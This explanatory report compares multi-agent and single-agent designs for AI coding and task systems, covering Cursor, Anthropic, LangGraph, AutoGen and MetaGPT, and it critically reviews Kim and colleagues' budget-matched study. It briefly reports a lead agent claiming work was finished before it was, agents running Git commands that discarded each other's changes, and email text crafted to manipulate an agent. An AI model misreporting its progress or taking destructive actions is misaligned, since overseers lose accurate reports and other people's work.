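Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes the versions that followed. In one, a single lead agent planned, delegated, reviewed, merged and judged the work. It paused at random, did workers' tasks itself and claimed the work was finished before it was. In the version Cursor kept, the main planner writes no code. It hands parts of the project to subplanners, and every worker sends its planner a written handoff with its results, concerns and departures from the plan. The system ran for a week without human intervention and made about 10 million tool calls. According to Willison, about 2,000 agents ran at once, with about 300 on each machine.

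Lin acknowledges that the browser's code was imperfect. When Cursor required every commit (a saved set of changes) to be correct, one small error could stop the whole system because many agents would try to fix it and get in each other's way. Cursor decided to accept a small, steady rate of errors and recommends a final clean-up before release.

For its SQLite project, published in July 2026, Cursor ran an old and a new version of its system with the same models for the same amount of time. The agents had the 835-page manual but no source code, tests or internet access. After four hours, the new version passed between 73% and 85% of a hidden test suite, depending on the models, while the old version passed between 11% and 77%. Every run of the new version later reached 100%.

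The old version's main problem was coordination. In a two-hour run with the model Grok 4.5, its agents made 68,000 commits and caused more than 70,000 merge conflicts, which are clashing changes to the same files. Planners with no information about each other built three separate SQL packages. In the new version, planners make the design decisions themselves, agents record decisions in shared documents, and a neutral agent resolves merge conflicts. Both versions used the same models, so the comparison is good evidence that how a team divides its work matters a great deal.

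Cursor's report is weaker evidence that a team is better than one agent, because it includes no graded comparison with a single agent. Lin suspects that the system scales more because of its short contexts than because of its parallel work. A planner's context never fills up with code, and a worker's context holds only one narrow task.

*Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*, published by The Decoder, lists the cost of each combination of models. The run cost $10,565 with GPT-5.5 as both planner and worker, and $1,928 with Grok 4.5 in both roles. With Cursor's cheaper Composer 2.5 as the worker, it cost $2,234 when Claude Fable 5 was the planner and $1,339 when Claude Opus 4.8 was. Workers used at least 69% of the tokens in every run, so using a cheap model for them saves a lot. Cost is therefore a separate argument for a lead agent, since an expensive model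 can make the few difficult decisions and leave the rest to a cheaper one. Cursor has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the price differences are large.

Carlini's 16 agents had no lead agent. Each one claimed a task by adding a file to the shared code repository, and the version-control program Git prevented a second agent from claiming the same task. This worked while there were hundreds of separate failing tests, because each agent could take a different one. But compiling the Linux kernel was effectively one big task, so the agents all ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini then had his test program compile most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and a random selection with the agents' new compiler, so that different agents found different bugs. This meant the test program divided the work, which a lead agent would otherwise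 have had to do.

The finished compiler can build Linux, but it relies on GCC for one part of the process on x86 computers, and new features often broke old ones. The compiler expert Chris Lattner called it a "competent textbook implementation" in a review quoted in Willison's *The Claude C Compiler*.

### Many readers and one writer

In Anthropic's research system, the subagents only search and report, and the lead agent writes the answer. Cognition's current rule makes much the same compromise by letting several agents contribute but only one write.

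At the refund desk, one subagent could read the order, another the payment records and a third the customer's earlier emails. Only the lead agent would have the tools to pay and email the customer. If the payment records show that the shop has already refunded $20, the lead agent pays the remaining $20 and says so in the email. As with a single agent, the payment and the email are then likely to agree. A developer who wants a person to approve payments also needs to add that step in only one place.

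This design helps less when most of the job is writing. Eight subagents can read 40 documents at once, but one agent still has to write the whole report or program. Sumner avoided this limit by giving each piece of Bun its own writer and working on many pieces at once. In each loop, one Claude wrote code, two others looked for faults and a fourth applied the corrections. At one stage, 16 of these loops ran in parallel. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume that the code was wrong. In one case, they caught an error that the compiler had accepted, in which the code freed memory that another library was still using.

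The loops had separate writers, which interfered with each other. About two minutes into the first full run, one agent ran a Git command that sets aside all uncommitted changes, another ran the command that restores them, and then an agent ran one that discards everything. Sumner banned these commands and divided the agents among four copies of the repository. Anthropic's research subagents can't undo each other's work in this way, though they can duplicate a search.

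Cursor also used reviewers. Some saw a worker's full record, some only its output, and some only the code. Lin found that no single kind of reviewer caught everything and that combining them helped. He suspects that the reviews did much to maintain quality, but he gives no measurement of their effect.

### Weak points of the lead agent

A lead agent has to describe each subtask to an agent that knows nothing else about the request. At first, Anthropic allowed short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then looked into the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others both investigated the supply chains of 2025. Similarly, when Cursor told its agents to implement web specifications, they spent their time on features that browsers rarely use. More detailed instructions helped in both cases. But a lead agent often writes its instructions before anyone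 has done the reading, so it may not know which details matter, a problem that Cognition's manager agents also had.

Summaries limit how much a lead agent can check. It can investigate if two subagents report different dates for the same event, but if one subagent misreads a date in a document that no other agent reads, its report looks just like a correct one. Anthropic recommends that subagents save long outputs, such as code or full reports, to files and send the lead agent a reference. This avoids what Anthropic calls a "game of telephone", but opening a file uses some of the lead agent's context.

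The whole system also depends on the lead agent. In Anthropic's system, the lead agent can't redirect subagents while they work, and one slow search can hold up everything else. Anthropic expects that letting agents work without waiting for each other will make the system faster, but will also make it harder to keep results consistent and stop errors from spreading. It has also found that small changes to the lead agent can unpredictably change how subagents behave.

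Cursor ran into similar limits. One early design could go no faster than its slowest worker, and an agent that checked and merged the work of hundreds of others became a bottleneck, so Cursor removed it. Adding subplanners reduced the main planner's load, but separate planners could then build the same component twice, as they did with the SQL packages. Cursor now instructs each planner to ensure that no two parts it delegates involve the same design decision, so the planner has to anticipate those decisions before it divides the work.

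## The case for chained, event-driven and publish/subscribe pipelines

A lead agent plans while it runs, so a bad division of the work can spoil everything its subagents do. Some developers prefer to write the order of the work in ordinary code beforehand. Models then handle only the stages that need language or judgement, and engineers can test or replace each stage separately.

In the Agentic AI Foundation's *How to Build Reliable AI Agent Systems for Production* (2026), Angie Jones gives an example of what can go wrong without such code. A customer wants to change the delivery address on account 123, but the support ticket lists the wrong number, so the company's agent changes account 132. The customer database reports success because it can't check which account the customer meant. Jones argues that better prompts and stronger models improve an agent's responses but can't guarantee anything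 about its actions. She wants the model to propose an action, a separate policy service to allow or reject it, and an execution layer to carry it out. The permission could cover one change to the address on account 123 and expire after use.

ByteByteGo's newsletter article *Best Practices for Building AI Agents That Work in Production* similarly describes systems with live customers as mostly conventional code that calls a model at a few decision points. Both articles offer engineering advice without measurements, but arithmetic shows why the advice could work. Suppose a refund has four stages, and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others. It gets all four right in about 81% of cases (0.95⁴). If error-free code takes over two of the stages, this rises to about 90% (0.95²). The gain depends on having stages that code can do, such as comparing a delivery date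 with a 30-day limit. A stage that involves judging whether a customer's complaint describes a broken mug can't easily be moved to code.

The code also needs reliable information. If it checks a delivery date that an agent copied incorrectly, the refund may go through anyway, so the code should read the date directly from the order database.

A single agent can work under the same checks, for example with a payment tool that rejects late refunds, so Jones's argument supports putting limits in code however many agents there are. A pipeline also uses code to ensure that every required stage runs, and it gives each agent only the tools for its own stage. At the refund desk, the agent that reads customers' emails doesn't need access to payments. If an email contains text designed to manipulate the model, that agent can still file a false report, but it can't pay anyone.

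### A fixed chain

The simplest pipeline for the refund desk has two agents and two pieces of ordinary code. A case agent reads the customer's email, finds the order and fills in a form. A rule check looks up the delivery date and price and applies the 30-day limit. A payment service sends the money, and a reply agent writes to the customer. For a $40 mug that arrived cracked, the messages might be:

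```
case agent → rule check:        order 4417, asked 14 June, arrived cracked
rule check → payment service:   order 4417, approved, pay $40
payment service → reply agent:  order 4417, paid $40, confirmation P-881
reply agent → customer:         email about the refund
```

The developer sets the sequence of the four stages when writing the program, and it stays the same on every run. If the order arrived 31 days ago, the rule check passes "refused, pay $0" to the next stage, the payment service does nothing, and the reply agent writes a refusal.

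The messages hold the state of the case, and each stage receives only what the previous one passed on. In this example, the reply agent can't apologise for the cracked mug because the rule check didn't pass that detail on.

To add a fraud checker, the developer inserts a call to it between the rule check and the payment service. If the checker needs the text of the customer's email, the case agent and the rule check must both start passing it along.

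### A state graph

In a state graph, every stage reads and updates one shared record, and code uses that record to choose the next stage. Each stage is a node in the graph. The same refund would go like this:

| Node | Added to the shared record | Next node |
|---|---|---|
| Read case | Order 4417, customer's email, arrived cracked | Check rule |
| Check rule | Eligible, $40 owed | Pay |
| Pay | Confirmation P-881 | Reply |
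| Reply | Email sent | End |

After the rule check, a short function chooses the route:

```
if not eligible:         next = reply
else if owed > $200:     next = ask a person
else:                    next = pay
```

A late request now skips the payment node, and the reply agent can see that the mug was cracked. To add a fraud checker, the developer writes a new node, gives it a field for its result and changes the routing function. The checker can read the customer's email in the shared record, so no other node has to pass it on.

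LangGraph, a library from the company LangChain, works this way. According to LangChain's *Graph API*, a run advances in rounds called super-steps. Nodes that can work in parallel run in the same round, and their updates go into the shared record. LangGraph can save a checkpoint between rounds, but a node that stopped partway restarts from its beginning and may repeat its actions.

LangChain also warns against giving one node both a fixed connection and a routing function, because both can take effect. Suppose the developer adds a function that sends refunds to the fraud checker but keeps an old fixed connection from the rule check to payment. The payment and the fraud check could then run in the same round.

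The shared record is also risky because any node can write to any field, and a new value normally replaces the old one. A badly written reply node could overwrite the amount owed, which can't happen in the chain because the reply agent comes last and sends nothing back.

### Topics and subscriptions

In publish/subscribe messaging, components communicate by posting messages to named topics instead of calling each other. Every component that subscribes to a topic receives what others post there.

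| Topic | Posted by | Subscriber | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund requested | Case agent | Rule check | Order 4417, arrived cracked |
| Refund approved | Rule check | Payment service | Order 4417, $40 |
| Refund refused | Rule check | Reply agent | Order number and reason |
| Refund paid | Payment service | Reply agent | Order 4417, $40, confirmation P-881 |

No single program lists the steps. The rule check determines which topic a message is posted to, and the subscriptions determine which components act on it. The state of a case is spread across the messages and whatever each component has stored. To find out what follows an approval, an engineer has to look up which components subscribe to the approval topic.

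A common argument for publish/subscribe is that developers can add a component without changing the others. This works well for a component that only watches, but a fraud checker that must be able to stop payments requires a change to the payment service. If the checker only subscribed to "refund requested", the payment service would still pay as soon as it received an approval. To block payments, the checker could subscribe to "refund approved" and post to a new topic, "refund cleared". The payment service would then have to subscribe to "refund cleared" instead of "refund approved". If the developer forgets to remove the old subscription, the shop pays before the fraud check and might pay again after it.

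### MetaGPT's shared message pool

MetaGPT is a system for writing software with a team of agents modelled on a software company. Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023), in *MetaGPT*, blame errors in earlier systems partly on agents that chatted freely, since a fact can change as it passes through several conversations. Their agents exchange documents in set formats. If a user asks for a small game, the work goes as follows:

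1. A product manager agent writes a requirements document with user stories and a list of requirements.
2. An architect turns it into a list of files, data structures, interface definitions and a diagram of how the parts interact.
3. A project manager divides the design into tasks.
4. Engineers write the code.
5. A quality assurance engineer writes tests.

All agents post their documents to a shared message pool, and each subscribes to the kinds of document its role needs. For example, the architect mainly needs the requirements and can ignore test reports. An agent starts only when it has received everything it depends on. The refund desk could use the same rule to make the payment service wait for both an approval and a fraud clearance.

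With GPT-4, MetaGPT solved 85.9% of HumanEval's short programming problems and 87.7% of MBPP's on the first attempt, more than the earlier systems Hong and colleagues compared it with. But most of these problems require only a single function, so they are a weak test of coordination on a large program. The comparison on larger programs covered only seven tasks. MetaGPT also differed from its competitors in several ways, so the results don't show how much the pool or the document formats contributed.

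One result more directly supports using ordinary software to check code. In early versions, agents reviewed the code by reading it and missed some errors. Hong and colleagues then had the engineer agent run the code and its unit tests and correct the code up to three times, which raised the MBPP score by 5.4 percentage points. A single agent could run tests too, so the gain is not evidence for having five roles.

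The fixed roles also limit what MetaGPT can do. *Towards Semantic-based Agent Communication Networks* (2026) describes MetaGPT's protocols as tailored to one kind of task. A refund desk would need different roles and documents, and someone would have to decide in advance which facts each document should contain.

### AutoGen and Microsoft Agent Framework

AutoGen began as a Microsoft Research project for connecting agents. According to Microsoft's *AutoGen v0.4*, users of the first version struggled with its limited tools for debugging and intervention, among other problems. In January 2025, Microsoft released a complete redesign based on asynchronous messages, which let an agent continue without waiting for the recipient. The new core follows the actor model, in which each agent keeps its own state and affects the others only through messages that a program called the runtime delivers.

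Event-driven design suits agents that wait for something to happen. Microsoft Research's *WEF 2025 Leave Behind AutoGen* (2025) describes a mailbox agent that runs in the background, screens incoming emails and acts on its user's preferences. The refund desk's case agent could work the same way.

Microsoft's *Message and Communication* explains that AutoGen agents can send a message directly or broadcast it to a topic. The sender of a direct message names the recipient, can wait for an answer, and gets the error if the recipient fails. Broadcasts are one-way, so the runtime discards any reply. If a subscriber fails, the runtime logs the error but doesn't report it to the sender. The payment service therefore can't reply to the rule check's approval and has to post "refund paid" as a new message.

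Microsoft's *Topic and Subscription* describes each AutoGen topic as having a type and a source. At the refund desk, the type could be "refund requested" and the source the order number. The runtime would then send orders 4417 and 4418 to separate copies of the agent, creating each copy as needed. This keeps one customer's details out of another customer's case.

Microsoft Agent Framework has since succeeded AutoGen. The core AutoGen team built it with the team behind Semantic Kernel, another Microsoft library. Version 1.0 became generally available on 3 April 2026 for Python and .NET languages such as C#. An independent course, *AutoGen v0.4: Actor Model and Agent Framework*, describes AutoGen as in maintenance mode.

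Microsoft describes Agent Framework's workflows as graphs in which each node is an agent or ordinary code, and the connections between nodes can depend on what a message contains. It says the framework checks the graph when a developer builds it, including whether connected nodes use compatible message types and whether the starting node leads to every other node. If the developer forgot to connect the fraud checker, the second check would find the mistake before the system received any customer's case. A similar check is harder with AutoGen's topics because an application can add or remove subscriptions while it runs.

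### Today's AutoGPT platform

In 2023, AutoGPT's model chose every action, but on the current platform a user usually chooses the steps by placing blocks on a canvas and connecting them. AutoGPT's *Agent Builder Guide* describes each block as a single action, such as generating text or calling an outside service. Blocks accept and produce particular types of data, and the editor allows connections only between compatible types. The guide calls the whole arrangement an agent, though some arrangements may contain no model.

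A refund desk on this platform could start with a trigger block that activates when an outside event occurs, such as a new request. AutoGPT's *Data Flow & Execution* explains that a block runs once all its connected and required inputs have values. To make the payment block wait for a fraud checker, the user would connect the checker's output to a required input of the payment block. The connection alone wouldn't make the payment block refuse a suspicious case, so the user would also have to add a condition.

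The platform is still changing quickly. AutoGPT's *Organize files, share your work, connect Discord* (2026) reports that it had reached version 0.6.66 by early July 2026, and AutoGPT's *Changelog* lists updates into October. AutoGPT's *Smarter Automation, Fresher Design, Open for Business* (2026) reports that paid plans began between May and June. It also describes AutoPilot, a chat assistant that can build these arrangements and shows its plan first. A model can therefore build the graph, but the blocks still follow its connections.

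### Advantages of decoupling

Engineers call components decoupled if they depend on agreed messages rather than each other's inner workings. One advantage is that a developer can add capacity only where the system needs it. Suppose a faulty batch of mugs produces 1,000 refund requests, and the case agent takes a minute over each. One case agent would need almost 17 hours, but ten copies could finish in an hour and 40 minutes without any change to the rule check or payment service.

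The ten copies have to divide the requests. The Eclipse Foundation describes shared subscriptions, in which only one member of a group receives each message. With ordinary subscriptions, every copy would receive every request, and the shop might pay for each mug ten times.

Decoupling also makes parts easier to replace. A developer could switch the reply agent to a cheaper model without changing the payment service, provided the message format stays the same. The parts don't need to share a programming language either. AutoGen 0.4 could connect agents written in Python with agents written for .NET (Microsoft (2025)). But a fixed format doesn't ensure that a message is accurate. A new model may follow the format perfectly and still put "arrived cracked" where the customer wrote that the mug was the wrong colour.

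Messages can also outlast the component that sent them. Particular Software's *Publish-Subscribe* describes a system that puts a separate copy of each message in every subscriber's queue, so one subscriber can retry without involving the others. If the reply agent is down for an hour, its messages can wait in its queue. If the shop also keeps messages after delivery, it has a record of which component approved each refund and when. Publish/subscribe doesn't guarantee this record, so the developer has to choose a messaging system that stores messages and decide how long to keep them.

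### Costs of decoupling

The main drawback is that no component has to keep track of the whole task. Suppose the payment service issues the refund for the mug, but the reply agent never sends the email. The other components have all done their jobs, and none of them checks for the email. The developer can add a monitor that raises an alarm if an approved refund hasn't led to an email within an hour. But the monitor then has to include the intended order of events, which the topics had let the developer leave out of the components.

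Pipelines also depart further from Yan's principle of sharing full traces than a lead agent does. Many business tasks arguably don't need full traces, because the developer knows in advance what each stage requires. That is plausible for refunds, where checking the rule requires a date and making the payment requires an amount, but much less plausible for Cursor's browser, where one worker's choice could affect the others in ways nobody had listed.

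Events may also arrive in an inconvenient order. A customer might email to ask for a refund, then withdraw the request in a second email a minute later. If one copy of the case agent is still working on the first email, another copy may handle the second, find nothing to cancel and close it. The first copy then requests the refund. LangGraph runs nodes in rounds, which makes their order more predictable, but a fast node may have to wait for a slow one before the next round begins.

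Components can trigger each other in a cycle. The reply agent's email might set off an automatic out-of-office message, which reaches the case agent as new mail and leads to another reply. AutoGen doesn't deliver an agent's own broadcasts back to it, but this doesn't stop a cycle that passes through a second agent or a customer's mailbox. LangGraph limits the number of rounds in a run. The default limit has been 10,007 since version 1.1.4, so two alternating nodes could repeat their cycle about 5,000 times before the run stops. Even this limit might not stop the out-of-office cycle if each email starts a new run, but a cap on the number of emails per order would.

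An unread message may cause no error. In AutoGen, a message to a topic without subscribers reaches no agent. *Publish-subscribe*, from the documentation for the messaging system NATS, explains that a publisher doesn't learn whether anyone received its message. If a developer misspells "refund approved" in the rule check, the rule check keeps approving refunds, but the payment service never receives the messages. In a chain of direct calls, calling a component that doesn't exist would usually cause an error. Failures in AutoGPT's blocks can also go unnoticed. A failed block produces an error output, but the platform passes the error on only if the user has connected that output to something. Blocks that need the failed block's normal output don't run.

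### Who chooses the route

How messages travel is a separate question from who chooses where they go. A developer can combine either kind of messaging with either kind of routing:

| | Code chooses the route | A model chooses the route |
|---|---|---|
| Direct calls | A program calls the rule check and then the payment service | A lead agent decides which subagent to call next |
| Topics | The rule check compares the dates and posts to "refund approved" or "refund refused" | An agent reads the case and decides which of the two topics to post to |

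MetaGPT uses subscriptions, but its developers fixed the order of the roles, so it runs much like a chain. In AutoGen, an agent can instead send each tool call as a direct message to another component and use the reply to choose its next action, which reproduces the ReAct loop.

A diagram of a pipeline may not show whether fixed code or a model determines the next step. In LangGraph, the function that picks the next node can compare dates or call a model, and the graph may look the same either way. In a January release, AutoGPT (2026) added a mode to an existing block on its platform that lets a model run its own loop of tool calls. A user can therefore draw a fixed graph and still leave many decisions inside one block to a model.

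Extra copies of the case agent clear a backlog faster whether code or a model does the routing. Code makes the routes predictable, but using topics doesn't if a model decides where to post.

Code can only follow routes someone has foreseen. Suppose a customer received two mugs, one cracked, and wants a refund for one and a different colour for the other. None of the refund desk's topics covers the exchange. A model could divide the request sensibly, but a system routed only by code should send it to a person.

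A compromise is to let the model suggest a route and have code check it. LangGraph lets a developer declare which nodes a step may lead to, but LangChain describes this declaration as a way to tell the library which connections to draw, so enforcing a limit requires a separate check. The payment service is a good place for that check. If it issues refunds only for orders with a recorded approval from the rule check, a wrong route may delay a refund but can't cause the shop to pay one that breaks the 30-day rule.

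## Whether several agents outperform one on the same budget

Extra tokens probably explain part of the 90.2% gain that Anthropic reported for its team of research agents. Cursor published no score for a single agent. Tran and Kiela gave both sides the same number of thinking tokens, but their agents had no tools. Kim and colleagues ran a much larger comparison of agents with tools and aimed to give every design the same budget. The first version, from December 2025, covered 180 combinations of model, benchmark and design. The version for Nature Machine Intelligence, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), covers 260.

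### Five designs on six benchmarks

The study used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. All the designs had the same task prompts and tools but differed in which agents could message which others.

| Design | Who may message whom | Set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Single | Nobody | One agent with up to 10 iterations |
| Independent | Nobody | Three agents work separately, and a last step combines their answers |
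| Centralized | The lead agent and each subagent | One lead agent and three subagents, up to five rounds |
| Decentralized | Every agent and every other agent | Three agents debate for three rounds and settle on an answer |
| Hybrid | The lead agent and each subagent, with some messages between subagents | Centralized rounds plus limited direct exchange |

At the refund desk, a centralized team would be a lead agent with subagents that can't contact each other. An independent team would be three complete refund agents that each decide the case alone.

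The next table gives the single agent's average score on each benchmark and the relative change for the team designs that did best and worst. The last two rows are averages of the scores Kim and colleagues list for nine models.

| Benchmark | Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Questions for a junior financial analyst | 34.9% | Centralized, +81% | Independent, +57% |
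| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts across many web pages | 31.8% | Decentralized, +9% | Independent, −35% |
| WorkBench | Office tasks such as email and calendars | 62.9% | Decentralized, +6% | Independent, −11% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39% | Independent, −70% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported bugs in real software | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2% | Independent, −15% |
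| Terminal-Bench | Tasks on a computer's command line | 34.4% | Independent, +2% | Centralized, −19% |

On finance, the average score rose from 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%. Across all benchmarks and team designs, the mean change was −0.3%, because the gains on finance roughly cancelled the losses on planning. That mean depends on the mix of tasks, so it is a poor guide to any particular system.

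### Why teams gained on finance and lost on planning

A question about a company's prospects is easy to divide among subagents. One can study revenue, another costs, and a third how the company compares with its competitors. None has to wait for the others, and the lead agent can combine their findings.

Minecraft planning is hard to split among agents because every action changes the inventory that the next action depends on. To craft a diorite wall, a single agent can look up the recipe and place six blocks of diorite in the crafting grid. A centralized team might have one agent look up the recipe, a second check the inventory and a third do the crafting. The third agent does nearly all the useful work, and messages between the agents use up part of the budget. If two agents craft at once, each also changes the inventory that the other is working from.

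Kim and colleagues looked for this difference in the agents' traces. They sampled ten lines of reasoning from the agents' state before they exchanged messages and ten from the state afterwards, and estimated the chance of success from each set. The information gained is then

```
ΔI = ½ log(variance before / variance after)
```

where the variance measures how uncertain success still is. On finance, successful runs gained 1.4 bits on average and failed runs 0.4 bits. The information gained also correlated strongly with the benefit of using a team (r = 0.71). On planning, the correlation was weak enough to be chance (r = 0.18, p = 0.22). This fits the explanation that messages between finance agents carried useful findings and messages between planning agents mostly didn't.

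Their complexity score, which runs from 0 to 1, is less convincing. Finance and planning score nearly the same (0.407 and 0.419), and they take this as evidence that dependence between steps matters more than complexity. But they based the score partly on how much teams had lost on each benchmark, so it can't independently explain those losses. They also say teamwork stops being useful above about 0.40, which would rule out finance.

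### The 45% rule

The best-known result of the study is a rule that extra agents rarely help once a single agent gets more than about 45% of tasks right. It comes from an equation with 20 fitted coefficients that predicts a system's score. The rule uses two of its terms, in which n is the number of agents:

```
predicted score = … + a·log(1 + n) + b·P₁·log(1 + n)
```

Here P₁ is the single agent's score, in standard deviations from the average. Considering only these two terms, adding agents raises the prediction when a + b·P₁ is positive and lowers it when the sum is negative. The terms cancel at P₁ = −a/b. With the first version's estimates of a = 0.063 and b = −0.408, this happens at P₁ = 0.154, which Kim and colleagues convert to a score of about 45%.

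They then checked the rule on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, using eight models on each. The rule correctly predicted whether a team would help in 15 of the 16 cases. GPT-5 nano fixed 5% of the bugs alone and 35% in its best teams. Claude Sonnet 4 fixed 70% alone and at most 55% in a team. The clear exception was GPT-5, which fixed 65% alone and 70% in a decentralized team.

Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, point out that this check compares the single agent with the best of the four team designs. A developer has to choose a design before knowing which will be best. On Terminal-Bench, the rule predicts that teams will help Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini, but with each model only the independent team beat the single agent. A developer who had built a centralized team would have gained nothing with Gemini 2.0 Flash and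 lost 5 and 15 points with the two GPT models.

When each team design is counted separately, only one of 36 team results beat the single agent's where the single agent scored at least 45%, compared with 23 of 36 where it scored less. The rule is therefore much more useful as a warning against adding agents than as a reason to add them. The warning still has exceptions, such as WorkBench, where the single agent already averaged 62.9% but the decentralized team did slightly better.

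Chance also makes the rule look better than it is. Each of these scores comes from 20 tasks, so one task counts for five points and the margin of error on a score is about 20 points either way. If a single agent has a bad run by chance, its score falls and the team's apparent gain rises by the same amount. Low single-agent scores will therefore tend to go with large gains, even if teams have the same real effect everywhere. A team also can't gain more than 10 points over an agent that scores 90%. For this reason, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends measuring such effects in odds instead of percentage points.

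The journal article calls the threshold a "practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle", and this evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim.

### How the number of turns grows

A turn is one exchange in which an agent reasons and responds. Kim and colleagues fitted the total number of turns T to the number of agents:

```
T     = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

T(3)  = 2.72 × 3.5^1.724   ≈ 24
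T(6)  = 2.72 × 6.5^1.724   ≈ 69
T(10) = 2.72 × 10.5^1.724  ≈ 157
```

Going from three agents to six nearly triples the number of turns. Ten agents would take about 22 times the single agent's average of 7.2 turns. If the token budget stays the same, each turn has to be much shorter, so the researchers expect little benefit beyond three or four agents.

The predictions for six and ten agents are extrapolations, because the formula is based on teams of only three or four. The average number of turns also varied widely with the design, from 11.4 for independent teams to 44.3 for hybrid ones. In a separate test with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, so the practical limit isn't always three or four.

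### Whether the budgets were equal

| | Single | Independent | Decentralized | Centralized | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average turns | 7.2 | 11.4 | 26.1 | 27.7 | 44.3 |
| Reported overhead | 0% | 58% | 263% | 285% | 515% |
| Average success rate | 46.6% | 37.0% | 47.7% | 46.3% | 45.2% |
| Reported successes per 1,000 tokens | 67.7 | 42.4 | 23.9 | 21.5 | 13.6 |

The overheads measure extra turns, although the first version of the paper describes them in one place as extra tokens. A hybrid team took 44.3 turns and a single agent took 7.2, so the overhead is (44.3 − 7.2) / 7.2, or 515%. According to Kim and colleagues, every design had the same budget of reasoning tokens, with an average of 4,800 per run.

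The last row of the table doesn't fit this account. Hybrid teams succeeded almost as often as single agents, so with equal token use they should have had almost as many successes per 1,000 tokens. Their reported figure is about a fifth of the single agents', which implies that they used nearly five times as many tokens. This may be because the 4,800 tokens cover only reasoning, while the figures per 1,000 tokens also include messages and repeated context. The published iteration limits were also unequal. A single agent had 10 iterations, while three subagents with three iterations in each of five rounds could use 45.

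Unequal computation casts more doubt on the gains than on the losses. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi argues that a comparison shows a team does worse only if the single agent had no more computation than the team, and that a gain can be credited to the team's design only if the single agent had at least as much. The planning result meets the first condition, because the teams did worse despite taking more turns. The finance result may not meet the second, because some of the 81% gain could come from searching more. A single agent allowed 45 iterations might have narrowed the gap.

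### The 17.2-fold error amplification

In a January 2026 post on Google's research blog, Kim and colleagues reported that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times with a lead agent. They presented the difference under the heading "Architecture as a safety feature". Readers could easily take the first figure to mean that a team of independent agents fails 17 times as often as a single agent.

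That is arithmetically impossible here. The single agent failed on 53.4% of tasks, and 17.2 times 53.4% is more than 900%. The actual failure rates are close together:

| | Single | Independent | Decentralized | Centralized | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task failure rate | 53.4% | 63.0% | 52.3% | 53.7% | 54.8% |
| Relative to the single agent | 1.00 | 1.18 | 0.98 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Reported error amplification | 1.0 | 17.2 | 7.8 | 4.4 | 5.1 |

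In the first version of the paper, Kim and colleagues defined error amplification as the ratio of failure probabilities, which should have given the middle row. In the later version, they separate two measures and explain that the 17.2 is an estimate from the text of execution traces. They make one such estimate for each design and apply it to all six benchmarks. They also report that designs in which agents check each other's work made 22.7% fewer factual errors than a single agent, while independent teams made 4.6% more.

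The error amplification figure also does little to predict scores. In the later version's equation, it has no significant effect by itself. The first version found that error amplification did more harm on tasks with more tools (a coefficient of −0.097, p = 0.007). With the two added benchmarks, this coefficient became slightly positive and could easily be due to chance (0.022, p = 0.33). Error amplification is still associated with lower scores where the single agent does well.

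Some evidence still suggests that review by a lead agent helps. Single agents lost track of a fact they had already established in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases, compared with 24.1% for independent teams and 8.3% for centralized ones. But hybrid teams had a new problem, misunderstanding messages or dividing work wrongly in 12.4% of cases. A developer who chooses three independent agents over one might expect perhaps a fifth more failures on tasks like these, but not seventeen times as many.

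### Which findings survive stricter tests

The first version's equation explained 51.3% of the variation in scores it had not been fitted to (R² = 0.513). With the two extra benchmarks, this fell to 37.3%, or 41.3% when Kim and colleagues measured a model's ability by its average score as a single agent. The first version also reported an R² of 0.89 for predicting a benchmark left out of the data, but the later version describes such predictions as a challenge. Both versions report that the equation identifies the best design in 87% of held-out cases, but these cases come from benchmarks used to fit it.

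The later version adds two tests. The first accounts for the tendency of results on the same benchmark to be similar, which makes 260 results from six benchmarks weaker evidence than 260 unrelated results. The second, the Holm correction, accounts for the fact that some of 19 coefficients will look significant by luck. A coefficient passes a test if its p-value is below 0.05.

| Effect on the score | Original p | Allowing for six benchmarks | Holm correction |
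|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent's score | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.018 |
| Error amplification × single agent's score | 0.022 | 0.030 | Fails |
| Number of tools | < 0.001 | 0.172 | < 0.001 |
| Efficiency × number of tools | 0.002 | 0.205 | 0.026 |
| Single agent's score × number of agents | 0.004 | 0.105 | 0.084 |

Only the single agent's score passes both tests. Kim and colleagues take this as confirmation of the 45% rule, but it directly shows that teams score higher on the tasks and with the models where one agent scores higher. The rule depends on the last row, which fails both tests. Yang and Shi also note that it fails the first. The count of 36 team results supports the rule better than the equation does.

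The finding that having many tools hurts teams more than single agents is also hard to interpret. It rests on a negative coefficient for efficiency multiplied by the number of tools. Single agents are the most efficient, so this term lowers their predicted scores the most. In the paper's example with 16 tools, it subtracts 2.46 from the single agent's predicted score and 0.39 from a hybrid team's. A separate term for overhead counts against teams, but designs differed only slightly on WorkBench, the benchmark with 16 tools.

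### Prompts and models

Kim and colleagues used the same untuned prompts for every design. This keeps the comparison simple but may disadvantage teams, because Anthropic and Cursor both found that teams needed detailed instructions about dividing the work. A team with better prompts might have lost less on planning, though prompts probably couldn't make the steps independent.

The models are mostly from 2025, with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the newest from OpenAI and Anthropic in the main comparison. A smaller test used three later ones on BrowseComp-Plus:

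| Model | Single agent | Best team | Hybrid, predicted | Hybrid, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 48% | 56% | 39% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36% | 50% | 56% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34% | 48% | 56% | 40% |

Teams helped more when the single agent was weaker, which fits the 45% rule. But the equation predicted that hybrid teams would be the best design for all three models, and it was wrong each time. Independent teams also did slightly better than the single agent with both Gemini models, contrary to the main results.

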